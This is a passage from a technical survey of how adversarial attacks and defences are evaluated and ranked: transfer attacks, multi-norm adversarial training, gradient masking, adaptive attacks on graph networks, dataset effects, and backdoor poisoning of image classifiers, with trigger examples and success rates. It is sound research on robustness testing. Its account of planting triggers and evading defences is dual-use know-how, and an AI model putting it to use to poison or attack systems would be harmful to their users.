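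One attack, LGV, depended much less on matching when the targets were undefended. It led against these targets in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and surrogate, and Admix led in the other, ImageNet with undefended surrogates. With the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, LGV caused an error rate of 95.48% on undefended targets, compared with 32.78% for the next best attack. With the same surrogate, LGV caused an error rate of only 16.08% on defended targets and ranked sixth out of nine attacks.

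LGV trains its surrogate further at a high learning rate before building the attack. Fenaux and colleagues think this gradually removes the surrogate's robustness, making it similar to an undefended model. That would explain both results. They did not measure the surrogate's robustness after the extra training, which would be a simple check.

If a defended surrogate helps against defended targets, one might expect a more robust surrogate to help more. Fenaux and colleagues tested ten CIFAR-10 surrogates, spread from the least to the most robust, and found correlations between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack. They conclude that the surrogate's robustness hardly matters. With only ten surrogates, though, a moderate effect would be easy to miss. (Attackers face a related choice when they reuse a prompt from one language model on another.)

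### Which settings carry over

Three of these studies give enough figures to calculate a transfer loss. Each surrogate entry is an average over all nine attacks, with the better kind of surrogate for each group of targets taken as the tuned setting.

| Setting | Chosen for | Used on | Transfer loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of attacks, with budgets and step counts | one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network | other defences, architectures and datasets | 0 to 0.19 |
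| BPDA replacement | thermometer encoding | JPEG compression | 2.2 |
| BPDA replacement | JPEG compression | thermometer encoding | 14.8 |
| Surrogate, CIFAR-10 | undefended targets | defended targets | 6.46 |
| Surrogate, CIFAR-10 | defended targets | undefended targets | 50.58 |
| Surrogate, ImageNet | undefended targets | defended targets | 2.52 |
| Surrogate, ImageNet | defended targets | undefended targets | 25.05 |

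If a strong attack adjusts its own step size, the loss functions, stage order and step counts tuned on one adversarially trained image classifier work almost as well on another. One fixed attack is then good enough to rank such defences by robust accuracy. Workarounds designed for a particular defence transfer badly to others, and so do surrogates. Reusing a raw learning rate is risky for attacks as sensitive to it as C&W, although some attacks tolerate a wide range.

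There is little direct evidence. The near-zero losses all come from one method, and its ℓ∞ results use a single source model. The BPDA figures come from two defences. None of these studies reports how the best plain step size for one defence performs on another. Brendel and colleagues ran every setting on all six of their models, so their data could be used to build a complete table of transfer losses for PGD, C&W and their own attack.

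## Defences fitted to one kind of attack

A model adversarially trained on one attack may resist that attack well but fail against one bounded by a different norm, so its rank depends on which attack the evaluator runs.

On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 values of an image slightly, for a total change of up to 48. An ℓ1 budget of 2000/255 limits the total to about 7.8, but the attacker can concentrate it on a few values and change seven of them all the way from 0 to 1. Training against the ℓ∞ attack never includes changes that large to a single value, so it does not train the model to withstand them.

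A model trained on both attacks might still resist both. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) studied this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, first on an artificial task and then on images.

### A task where no model resists both

In the artificial task, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x₀, is strongly related to the label, and d others are weakly related to it:

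$$x_0=\begin{cases}y&\text{with probability }p_0\\-y&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,1),\qquad \eta=\alpha/\sqrt d.$$

Suppose p₀ = 0.95, d = 10,000 and α = 2, so that η = 0.02. A classifier that uses only x₀ is right 95% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.04 can't change the sign of x₀, but an ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip it from 1 to −1, which reduces accuracy to 5%.

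A classifier that adds up the weak features has the opposite problem. Their sum has a mean of 200y and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches y about 98% of the time. The ℓ1 attacker can move the sum by at most 2. The ℓ∞ attacker can move every feature by 0.04 in the wrong direction, which changes the mean to −200y and cuts the classifier's accuracy to about 2%.

Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier, however complicated, does well against both attackers. Take an input with label +1 after the ℓ∞ attack. Its first feature still points to +1, while the others now look like those of a −1 input. An input with label −1 looks exactly the same after the ℓ1 attacker has flipped its first feature. The classifier can't tell these two cases apart, so whatever share of the first it gets right, it gets the same share of the second wrong. The same argument works with the labels exchanged.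 Writing r∞ and r₁ for the two changes, the accuracies must therefore add up to one:

$$\Pr[f(x+r_\infty)=y]+\Pr[f(x+r_1)=y]=1.$$

The average of the two robust accuracies is at most 50%, no better than that of a classifier that always answers +1. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs of attacks mutually exclusive perturbations. They prove a slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ attacks paired with small rotations and shifts of an image.

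The conflict depends on the budgets. With an ℓ1 budget below 1, the attacker couldn't change the sign of x₀, and the classifier that uses only x₀ would resist both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh caution that their task is much simpler than real data. Their theorem shows that such a conflict can exist, but measuring its size on photographs requires experiments.

### The conflict on photographs

For each training image, they generated one adversarial example per attack. The "max" strategy trains on whichever example gives the highest loss, and the "avg" strategy trains on all of them. The table shows their results as percent accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with the two budgets given above. In the last column, an image counts only if the model resists every attack on it.

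| Trained against | Unaltered | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ1 attacks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| ℓ1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| both, "avg" | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| both, "max" | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Each specialist ranks first against its own attack and last against the other. The "max" model ranks first under neither norm but has the best worst-case result. If the two kinds of robustness did not conflict, one model could in principle reach 66.2% in the last column, so combining them loses about 5 points. Both combined models classified all their training examples correctly, so the loss appears only on new images, and more training data might reduce it.

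The last column also depends on how much the failures under different attacks overlap. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) uses this overlap to gauge how severely two norms conflict. The "max" model's failures overlap almost completely. It classifies only 4.6% of images correctly under the ℓ∞ attacks but not the ℓ1 attacks, and 1.4% correctly under the ℓ1 attacks but not the ℓ∞ attacks. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the attack.

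A model that resists two kinds of change separately may still be weak against an attacker who mixes them in one image, using part of each budget. Tramèr and Boneh prove that mixing two norms gives no advantage over choosing the better one if the classifier is linear around each input. On CIFAR-10, mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ changes with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0% for a CIFAR-10 model trained on both kinds and from 83.8% to 62.6% for an MNIST model trained the same way.

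### A false lead on MNIST

The loss from combining norms looks much larger on MNIST, where Tramèr and Boneh trained against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. The best models trained against a single norm kept 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% accuracy under those attacks. If the norms did not conflict, one model could therefore reach 71.8% against all three, but their best model reached only 52.4%. Part of this gap comes from gradient masking.

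The evidence comes from the ℓ2 results, where three attacks had the same budget of 2. PGD and C&W use gradients, while the Boundary Attack uses only the model's predicted labels. The last column gives accuracy when each image is attacked with whichever of the three works best on it.

| Trained against | PGD | C&W | Boundary Attack | Strongest per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 78.1 | 78.4 | 14.0 | 11.3 |
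| all three, "avg" | 77.7 | 72.3 | 64.6 | 58.3 |
| all three, "max" | 75.7 | 71.8 | 59.7 | 56.0 |
| ℓ2 | 74.7 | 74.5 | 81.7 | 71.8 |
| ℓ1 | 53.0 | 52.0 | 69.7 | 50.6 |

The ℓ∞ model ranks first under ℓ2 when PGD is the only attack, ahead of the model trained for ℓ2, but falls to last when the Boundary Attack is included.

Tramèr and Boneh traced the cause to the ℓ∞ model's first layer, which largely filters out pixel values below about 0.3. Most pixels in these images are 0, and the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 can't push them past the threshold, so the filter is a real defence against ℓ∞ attacks. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 2 can raise four pixels from 0 to 1. But the gradient at 0 doesn't show which pixels to raise, because raising a pixel has no effect until it crosses the threshold. This hinders PGD, which follows the gradient, but not the Boundary Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

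The models trained against all three norms use the same kind of filter. Training rewarded them for defeating gradient-based attacks, which they could do by masking the gradient. The 19-point gap on MNIST therefore reflects a failure of the training method as well as a possible conflict between norms. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on attacks that use no gradients, though this would take a lot of compute.

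A defence that only looked strong loses its rank under a better attack with the same norm and budget, so it needs a better test. When the trade-off is real, specialised defences keep their strengths under better attacks, and the evaluator has to decide which attacks matter. The CIFAR-10 conflict looks real for ℓ1, where the label-based attack was much weaker than the gradient-based ones on every model. For ℓ∞, Tramèr and Boneh ran only PGD on CIFAR-10, so a stronger attack might still change those results.

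### Attacks that the defender did not train on

Defenders may also face attacks that no norm describes well. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defences on CIFAR-10 against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. None of the defences had been trained on all nine types. Besides ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, the types were colour changes, small shifts in pixel positions, elastic distortion, two attacks based on JPEG compression, and attacks limited by a measure of how different two images look to people.

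Some attacks are harder than others, so raw accuracy would be a poor basis for comparison. Dai and colleagues therefore divide a defence's accuracy under each attack by that of a specialist, a small network trained on exactly that attack:

$$\mathrm{CR}(h,P)=100\times\frac{\text{accuracy of defence } h \text{ under attack } P}{\text{accuracy of the specialist for } P}.$$

If the specialist keeps 60% accuracy and the defence keeps 30%, the defence's competitiveness ratio is 50. A defence's final score is either the average or the lowest of its ratios over the 180 attacks.

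The average and worst-case scores put different defences first. The best average is 67.76, from a model trained on three norms with extra data. The three defences with the best worst-case scores have ratios of only 3.30, 3.04 and 2.47, and rank between fourth and sixth by average score. They also have the lowest accuracy on unaltered images, about 72%, compared with 89% for the model with the best average. Every defence does worse than random guessing under at least one attack, and the worst-case scores are so close to zero that their order is little help in choosing a defence.

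Extra training data can improve the average, as can training on more norms. The second-best defence, which scored 65.44, was trained only on ℓ2 attacks but with a million additional synthetic images. The third-best, which scored 63.54, was trained on three norms without extra data. The winning model used the same method as the third-best but with extra data, so data accounts for much of its lead.

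Extra data did not help the worst case in a separate test by Dai and colleagues. They added synthetic images to a small network trained on attacks that limit visible differences. Its average ratio rose to 69.14, but its worst-case ratio hardly changed. (This test used weaker ℓp attacks than the leaderboard, so the 69.14 isn't directly comparable with the leader's score.)

Longer training also raised the average while lowering the worst case. Dai and colleagues attributed the fall to elastic distortion because the lowest ratio rose for every other attack type. Even the best of the 16 defences averaged only 38.48 against elastic attacks. A defender could stop training at different points depending on whether they want the best average or the best worst case.

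Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, examined how training on one attack affects robustness to others. They took a CIFAR-10 model that resisted ℓ∞ attacks, fine-tuned it on one attack at a time for three epochs, and measured the change in robust accuracy against the others. The 21 attacks they considered included fog, blur and image distortions as well as the usual norm-bounded attacks.

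Training on norm-bounded attacks improved robustness to most of the other kinds, but training on most of the other kinds reduced robustness to norm-bounded attacks. The changes summed to −0.355, a net loss in robustness. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on the attacks in sequence, so some of these effects may depend on the order.

Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to how far training moves the model's parameters. A small step can lower the average loss over two attacks if their gradients roughly agree, but a large step can overshoot, especially where the loss curves sharply. Their method therefore switches attacks often. It estimates how much recent training on each attack reduced the loss under every attack, then trains more often on the attacks that helped most while still trying neglected ones. They report better overall robustness with little computation.

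Progress on the conflict between norms is hard to compare across papers because they use different scores and budgets. *S2O* (2026) measures joint accuracy, which counts an image only if the model resists attacks under all three of ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1. It reports the best joint accuracy so far for two sets of budgets, one with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and the other with 8/255. *Generalist++* (2025) defines "union robustness" as the average of the scores under ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ specialist in the CIFAR-10 table above averages about 44% over the table's two norms, but it resists both attacks on only 16.4% of images.

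In 2019, joint training had already removed most of the conflict between defending against two known norms with small perturbation budgets. Attack types not seen in training remain harder to defend against. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) proposes updating a model as new attacks appear instead of relying on one round of training to cover them all.

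### The learning rate as a defence

Even without adversarial training, a defender's training settings can favour resistance to one kind of attack over another. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) varied the learning rate and three other settings of ordinary training, then tested the models against one attacker who uses surrogate models and another who queries the target.

They expected a lower learning rate to help against the surrogate attacker and hurt against the query attacker, for the following reasons:

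1. Training with a lower learning rate tends to end at a sharper minimum, where small changes to the model's parameters raise the loss quickly.
2. A model at a sharper minimum also tends to be less smooth in its inputs, meaning that its gradient changes more quickly as the image changes.
3. The gradients of a less smooth model tend to point in different directions from those of a typical surrogate, so examples built on the surrogate transfer less well.
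4. A less smooth model may need only a small change to the image before it makes an error, which makes the query attacker's search easier.

They checked the second and third steps on CIFAR-10. Lower learning rates did make the models less smooth. The median similarity between the target's gradients and those of a surrogate trained at the default rate also fell, from about 0.25 to nearly 0, where 1 would mean identical directions.

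The theory for the third step gives an upper limit on the probability that an example built on the surrogate fools both models. The limit rises with each model's ordinary error, the attacker's budget, the size and similarity of the gradients, and the curvature of the loss. Zimmer and Karame conclude that a less smooth target lowers the limit. But a less smooth target has more curvature, which raises the limit in their formula. Their conclusion therefore requires the fall in gradient similarity to outweigh the rise in curvature, which they do not prove. Even a lower limit would not guarantee fewer successful attacks, so the support for this step comes from the experiments.

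The inequality behind the fourth step gives a minimum size for any change that raises the loss to a chosen threshold. With no curvature, this minimum is the required rise in the loss divided by the length of the gradient, and curvature lowers it. If the loss has to rise by 1 and the gradient has length 2, the minimum is 0.5 with no curvature, 0.25 with a curvature of 1, and zero with a curvature of 2. A less smooth model therefore has a weaker guarantee, although an attacker may need a larger change than the minimum.

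For the experiments, the surrogate attacker used ten models trained with default settings. The query attacker used Square Attack with 500 queries per image. Both had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Besides single models, Zimmer and Karame tested ensembles, which average the outputs of several models. In some ensembles, each member trained on a separate part of the data. These are some of their results, in percent:

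| Target | Learning rate | Unaltered | Surrogate attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |
| One model, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 95 | 0 | 26 |
| Three models on separate data, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 83 | 66 | 32 |
| Three models on separate data, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 92 | 7 | 48 |
| One model, ImageNet | 0.001 | 47 | 20 | 12 |
| One model, ImageNet | 0.1 | 69 | 11 | 34 |

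In each pair, the model with the lower learning rate is more robust to the surrogate attack and less robust to the query attack, so neither ranks first overall. The three-model ensemble showed the largest effects. Its accuracy under the surrogate attack rose from 2% at the highest learning rate to 66% at a rate of 0.001, and its accuracy under the query attack rose from 20% at the lowest rate to 48% at a rate of 0.1.

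The same pattern appears on ImageNet, but the benefit of a low rate is small. Compared with the default, the lowest rate raised accuracy by 9 points under the surrogate attack and lowered it by 22 points on unaltered images. A model with 47% accuracy on unaltered images may just need more training, so this result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its practical value.

The surrogates may also explain part of the gain on CIFAR-10. All ten used the default learning rate, and Fenaux and colleagues found that attacks usually work better when the surrogate resembles the target. An attacker who suspected a low learning rate could train surrogates at a low rate too, but Zimmer and Karame report no such test. Some of the resistance at low rates could therefore come from a mismatch between surrogate and target that this attacker would remove.

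### Tuning for both attackers

Zimmer and Karame then looked for settings that work against both attackers. For each type of model, they tried 100 combinations of learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size using NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with more than one goal. The algorithm kept the combinations with the best trade-offs between accuracy on unaltered images and the lower of the two robust accuracies, and generated new combinations from them. The table compares the chosen settings with the average over all the settings in their earlier experiments.

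| Target, CIFAR-10 | Settings | Unaltered | Surrogate attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | average | 92 | 8 | 28 |
| One model | chosen | 87 | 51 | 30 |
| Seven models, full data | average | 94 | 7 | 42 |
| Seven models, full data | chosen | 90 | 47 | 46 |
| Five models, data split evenly | average | 86 | 43 | 39 |
| Five models, data split evenly | chosen | 87 | 62 | 44 |
| Three models, data split unevenly | average | 86 | 32 | 37 |
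| Three models, data split unevenly | chosen | 90 | 51 | 47 |

The conflict is weaker when all four settings can change together. In the earlier experiments, which varied one setting at a time, the best scores for the seven-model ensemble were 52% under the surrogate attack and 50% under the query attack, with different settings for each. The compromise, which used the same settings for both attacks, reached 47% and 46%. Across the four types of model, it scored at most 12 points below the best result against the surrogate attack and at most 6 below the best against the query attack. For single models and ensembles with the full data, its accuracy on unaltered images was also 4 or 5 points lower than the average.

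Small differences in the query column mean little. The single model's accuracy under the query attack was 26%, 28%, 29% and 34% in the four experiments that used the default settings. The 2-point improvement from the search is much smaller than this 8-point spread. The gains against the surrogate attack are generally much larger.

Adversarial training still did better than any of these compromises, beating the tuned models by an average of 21 points. The differences that Zimmer and Karame report imply that its accuracy was 69% under the surrogate attack, 68% under the query attack and 86% on unaltered images. It ranked first under both attacks, even though the order of the ordinary models depended on the attack.

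Its main disadvantage is the computation it requires, which Zimmer and Karame put at up to 40 GPU hours per model. The settings they chose needed 41 epochs of ordinary training on average, compared with 186 for the defaults. Those figures exclude the search for these settings, which involved training models with 100 different combinations.

### Graph defences built around known attacks

Defences for graph neural networks show what can happen when designers fit a defence to a static attack. These networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, using each node's features and connections. The attacker usually adds or removes connections, up to a limit called the budget, either before training (poisoning) or afterwards (evasion).

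In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 49 published defences and found that almost none had been tested against an adaptive attack. Many designers had looked for a property that distinguished an existing attack's changes from ordinary connections, then built a filter based on it. Jaccard-GCN, for example, removes connections between nodes with little in common, because earlier attacks tended to add such connections. An attacker who knows this can add connections between similar nodes instead.

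SVD-GCN relies on the fact that an attack called Nettack mostly affects the finer detail in a graph's table of connections. The defence replaces the table with a simplified version that keeps only the main patterns. Nettack does badly because it uses its limited number of changes on connections that the simplification removes. A gradient-based attack also does badly, because differentiating through the simplification gives unstable gradients.

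To attack SVD-GCN, Mujkanovic and colleagues kept the simplified version of the original graph fixed and added the attacker's changes to it. They weighted each change by how well it fitted the graph's main patterns, and hence how likely it was to survive the filter. This approximation has usable gradients. As with BPDA, they used it only to find the attack, then tested the attack on the complete defence.

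Before running any experiments, they chose seven defences to attack, mostly the best-known of each type. None was based on adversarial training. For each attack, they replaced steps without useful gradients, changed the loss where necessary and tuned settings such as the learning rate. A graph attack called Metattack sometimes did better with plain gradient descent than with Adam, the optimiser that won most often in Sheatsley's tests.

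All seven defences lost much of their originally reported robustness, and some did worse than an undefended network. On the citation graph Cora ML, SVD-GCN's accuracy fell to 24% in one test setting and 9% in another. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that even their non-adaptive attacks were stronger than those in common use.

These failures resemble the false lead on MNIST more than the conflict on CIFAR-10. The attacker's budget and goal stayed the same, and the better attacks removed much of the defences' apparent advantage. The original rankings had measured how well each defence filtered out particular static attacks.

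Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs so that designers can test new defences on them before building an adaptive attack. This test can reveal a weakness with little effort, but passing it proves much less than failing it, because the graphs are themselves a static attack and a designer could fit the next defence to them.

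## How the dataset changes the scores of attacks and defences

A change of dataset can alter a score even when the attack and the defence stay the same. Sometimes every method's score moves in the same direction and the ranking doesn't change. The ℓ0 attack VFGA, for instance, came third in its group on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although its success rate fell by 31 points. A ranking can change only if the new dataset helps some methods more than others.

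Datasets usually differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why rankings change between them. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of research on how data affects adversarial robustness, groups studies by the property of the data they examine, including the number of examples, the number of features, the distribution of the data and the separation between classes. Some experiments have varied one of these properties while holding most of the others fixed.

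### The same images with different pixel values

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, altered the pixel values of images without changing what the images show. They then trained and tested new models on the altered images. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, while CIFAR-10 has many intermediate values. To make CIFAR-10 more like MNIST, they "saturated" each pixel value x:

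$$\hat x=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}.$$

Level p = 2 leaves the images unchanged. Higher levels push pixel values towards 0 or 1, so 0.6 becomes 0.72 at level 4 and 0.83 at level 8. The MNIST images were changed in the opposite direction, by smoothing the edges of the digits to create more grey pixels. The table gives accuracy in percent, with ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST.

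| Version of the dataset | Ordinary model, unaltered inputs | Adversarially trained, unaltered inputs | Adversarially trained, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, level 1 | 93.8 | 77.5 | 33.0 |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0 | 85.4 | 43.2 |
| CIFAR-10, level 4 | 93.8 | 80.4 | 64.0 |
| CIFAR-10, level 16 | 92.9 | 79.9 | 79.4 |
| MNIST, black and white only | 98.5 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| MNIST, original | 99.3 | 99.2 | 95.1 |
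| MNIST, most smoothed | 99.0 | 97.9 | 83.1 |

Saturating CIFAR-10 to level 16 lowers the ordinary model's accuracy by about 2 points but raises its robust accuracy by 36 points. Robust accuracy probably rises because saturation enlarges small differences between pixels while the attacker's budget stays the same. Values of 0.49 and 0.51 differ by less than the budget of 8/255, so the attacker can turn one into the other. At level 8 they become 0.31 and 0.69, which are much too far apart for the attacker to do this.

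The MNIST result doesn't depend on how well PGD works. Ding and colleagues also used a training method that gives a proven upper limit on the error under any allowed attack. The limit was 3.00% for black-and-white MNIST and 37.70% for the original.

The brightness of a dataset's images also affects robustness scores. When Ding and colleagues lightened or darkened CIFAR-10 images, ordinary accuracy hardly changed but robust accuracy varied widely. The same training method could therefore get quite different robustness scores on images from two cameras with different exposure settings.

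Even which dataset is harder depends on the measure. Ordinary models reached 92.7% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and 88.3% on a version reduced to the outlines of the clothes. Adversarially trained models under PGD attack reached 65.3% on the full pictures and 86.6% on the outlines.

Most of these results are shifts in the score of a single method. But Ding and colleagues also trained networks of different widths on every version of CIFAR-10, and the ranking of two of them reversed. On the original images, the standard network had 45.5% robust accuracy and one four times as wide had 43.2%. At level 4, the standard network had 60.4% and the wider one had 64.0%. The standard network led at all seven levels up to 3, and the wider one led at all seven from 4 upwards.

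Overfitting probably explains the switch. On the original images, the wide network had 90.3% robust accuracy on its own training data, 47 points more than on new images, while the narrow network's gap was only 5 points. At level 8 both had gaps of 20 to 22 points, so the wide network no longer overfitted much more than the narrow one. The leads are small, and the networks are two sizes of the same defence, but an evaluator choosing between them would still pick differently depending on the contrast of the images.

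### Space for the attacker and distance between classes

Ding and colleagues tested two explanations for the effect of saturation. One was that saturation greatly shrinks the set of changes an attacker can make, because a pixel at 0 can only go up and a pixel at 1 can only go down. To test this, they let PGD push pixels outside the valid range. Accuracy on fully saturated CIFAR-10 only fell from 79.7% to 79.4%, so the limit on allowed changes wasn't what protected the model.

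The other explanation was the distance between classes. If images of different classes are farther apart, a model can place its boundary farther from each class. Robust accuracy rose with this distance, but distance alone was not enough to predict it. Ding and colleagues narrowed the range of pixel values in the original and black-and-white versions of MNIST until the average distance between classes matched that of a smoothed version. Robust accuracy was 91.3% on the smoothed digits, 94.6% on the narrowed originals and 98.6% on the narrowed black-and-white digits.

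(The last result makes sense if one looks at single pixels. After shrinking, the two possible values are about 0.09 and 0.91, and a budget of 0.3 can't carry either of them to the middle.)

The usual budgets are also small compared with the distance between classes. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest one of another class on four image datasets. Apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images, the smallest distances were 3 to 7 times the usual budget. An accurate and robust classifier can therefore exist for these images, and scores on CIFAR-10 are low because one is hard to learn.

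None of these tests compared several attacks or defences, so they can't rule out that greater distance changes the ranking. We might expect all the scores to shift together, since greater distance should make every attack harder.

### More features and more classes

Extra features can help an ℓ∞ attacker a great deal, because the budget applies to each feature separately. Ding and colleagues give an example with d features spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the label depends only on whether the first feature exceeds 1/2, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can flip the label for about 6% of inputs. Now let the label depend on whether the sum of all the features exceeds d/2. With 3,072 features, the sum has a standard deviation of 16 and the attacker can move it by 96. Ding and colleagues prove that the robust error is at least

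$$1-\frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2},$$

or 92% here, although the best classifier makes no ordinary errors in either case.

Extra features don't help an ℓ2 attacker in this example, because the attacker can move the sum by at most ε√d, and the sum's standard deviation also grows in proportion to √d. More features can therefore make ℓ∞ attacks stronger relative to ℓ2 attacks, but they don't necessarily change the order of attacks within a norm.

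*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports tests on resized images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), in which robustness generally fell as the images grew. Except under the CW attack, robustness was also poor for very small images, perhaps because the models overfitted. Shrinking the images could therefore make a model look weaker under one attack but not another, and this kind of effect can change how attacks rank. In *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Pan and Zufelt tested attacks and defences on five image datasets and found that input size and contrast mattered most.

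*From Attack to Defense* (2024) reports that the dataset's effect on the ranking of models depended on the attack. Under the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, which use only predicted labels, small networks were the hardest to fool on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while medium-sized networks tended to be the hardest on ImageNet. Under SimBA, which tries simple changes and keeps the helpful ones, medium-sized networks did best on the CIFAR datasets as well.

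More classes in the dataset should also help all untargeted attacks, because they usually give an attack more nearby boundaries to cross. *From Attack to Defense* found that SimBA needed larger changes to the input when there were fewer classes.

Other effects are specific to one attack. The DLR loss uses the third-highest class score, so it needs modifying when there are only two classes. An attack that targets nine wrong classes in turn tries every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of them on ImageNet. Either effect can change which attack ranks first.

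### How many examples robust learning needs

A dataset may be large enough to train an accurate model but too small to train a robust one. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved this for a simple kind of data. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1 and d features drawn from a normal distribution with mean yθ and standard deviation σ. The entries of θ have a typical size of 1, and σ is proportional to the fourth root of d.

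With a suitable constant in σ, a single training example is enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%, with high probability. Robustness to an ℓ∞ attacker takes many more. For every learning algorithm, if the number of examples n is too small, the robust error is close to that of a classifier that always gives the same answer:

$$n\le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\text{expected robust error}\ge\tfrac12\Big(1-\tfrac1d\Big).$$

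Here c is a constant. A constant multiple of ε²√d examples is also enough, so the limit is nearly exact. For a fixed perturbation budget, going from MNIST's 784 features to CIFAR-10's 3,072 would double the number of examples needed.

Extra training examples can make a classifier harder to attack by reducing the noise in its weights. Suppose an input has 10,000 features, each with a mean equal to the input's label (+1 or −1) and a standard deviation of 5. A classifier trained on one example can multiply that example by its label, use the result as weights, and predict the sign of the weighted sum. For a new input with label +1, the sum averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so mistakes are rare. But the weights are mostly noise, and an attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.3 can push every feature against its weight and lower the sum by about 12,200. If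 the classifier averages 100 examples instead, most of the noise cancels and the same attacker can lower the sum by only about 3,000.

Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap on photographs. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fitted its training images almost perfectly even under attack, but on new images its robust accuracy was only 47%, compared with an ordinary accuracy of about 87%. On SVHN, ordinary accuracy stopped improving with more data well before robust accuracy did.

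The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the distribution. In a second model of the data, every feature is either +1 or −1 and agrees with the class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust than to be accurate. But a classifier that first replaces each feature by its sign needs no more examples to be robust than to be accurate, because a change smaller than 1 can't alter a sign. MNIST is close to this case, and adding a similar thresholding step to the network greatly reduced the number of examples it needed to be robust.

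This can change how defences rank. A threshold can give a defence a large advantage on MNIST, but on the normally distributed data the theorem rules out any method that needs fewer examples. Tramèr and Boneh also found this kind of thresholding filter in their MNIST models. A defence that leads on MNIST may do so because the pixels are nearly binary.

The benefit of more training data depends on the dataset. When Ding and colleagues varied the size of the training set, robust accuracy on the MNIST versions levelled off by 27,000 images, but on CIFAR-10 it was still rising with the full set. Extra training data also influenced the order of the defences in Dai's comparison. Unless every defence trains on the same data, a ranking of training methods partly reflects differences in their data.

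### Backdoor defences on three datasets

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a hidden trigger through the training data. For example, the attacker might add a small patch to some training images and relabel them as "cat". The trained model then classifies ordinary images normally but labels images with the patch as "cat". The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output, and the poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker altered.

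Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a type of review in computer security), examined 183 papers on backdoor defences. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. The team then ran some 3,000 experiments with 16 defences, five attacks and four network architectures on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

The order of the attacks changed even without a defence. These are average success rates in percent on one architecture, ResNet-18:

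| Attack | Trigger | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | small patch | 99.9 | 97.4 | 79.7 |
| Blended | faint overlay | 100.0 | 51.2 | 84.7 |
| WaNet | slight warping | 56.4 | 47.9 | 49.0 |
| AdvDoor | adversarial pattern | 5.9 | 99.2 | 0.0 |
| Narcissus | pattern on correctly labelled images | 0.1 | 84.0 | 0.7 |

AdvDoor is the strongest attack on CIFAR-100 but fails almost completely on MNIST and ImageNet. Narcissus also fails on those two datasets, and on ImageNet the number of classes is part of the reason. Narcissus leaves the labels correct, so it can only alter images of the class the attacker wants the model to predict. One class makes up 1% of CIFAR-100 but about 0.1% of ImageNet, so Narcissus couldn't poison as large a share of ImageNet as the other attacks did. The number of classes doesn't explain its failure on MNIST, where each class is about a tenth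 of the data.

To measure how much a defence varies, Abad and colleagues introduced the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS). For each experiment e, such as one attack on one architecture at one poisoning rate, take the attack success rate against the defence on each dataset and find the mean μ_e. The score is the average distance from that mean over all E experiments and all datasets in the set D:

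$$\mathrm{MADS}=\frac{1}{E\,|D|}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i\in D}\big|\mathrm{ASR}_{e,i}-\mu_e\big|.$$

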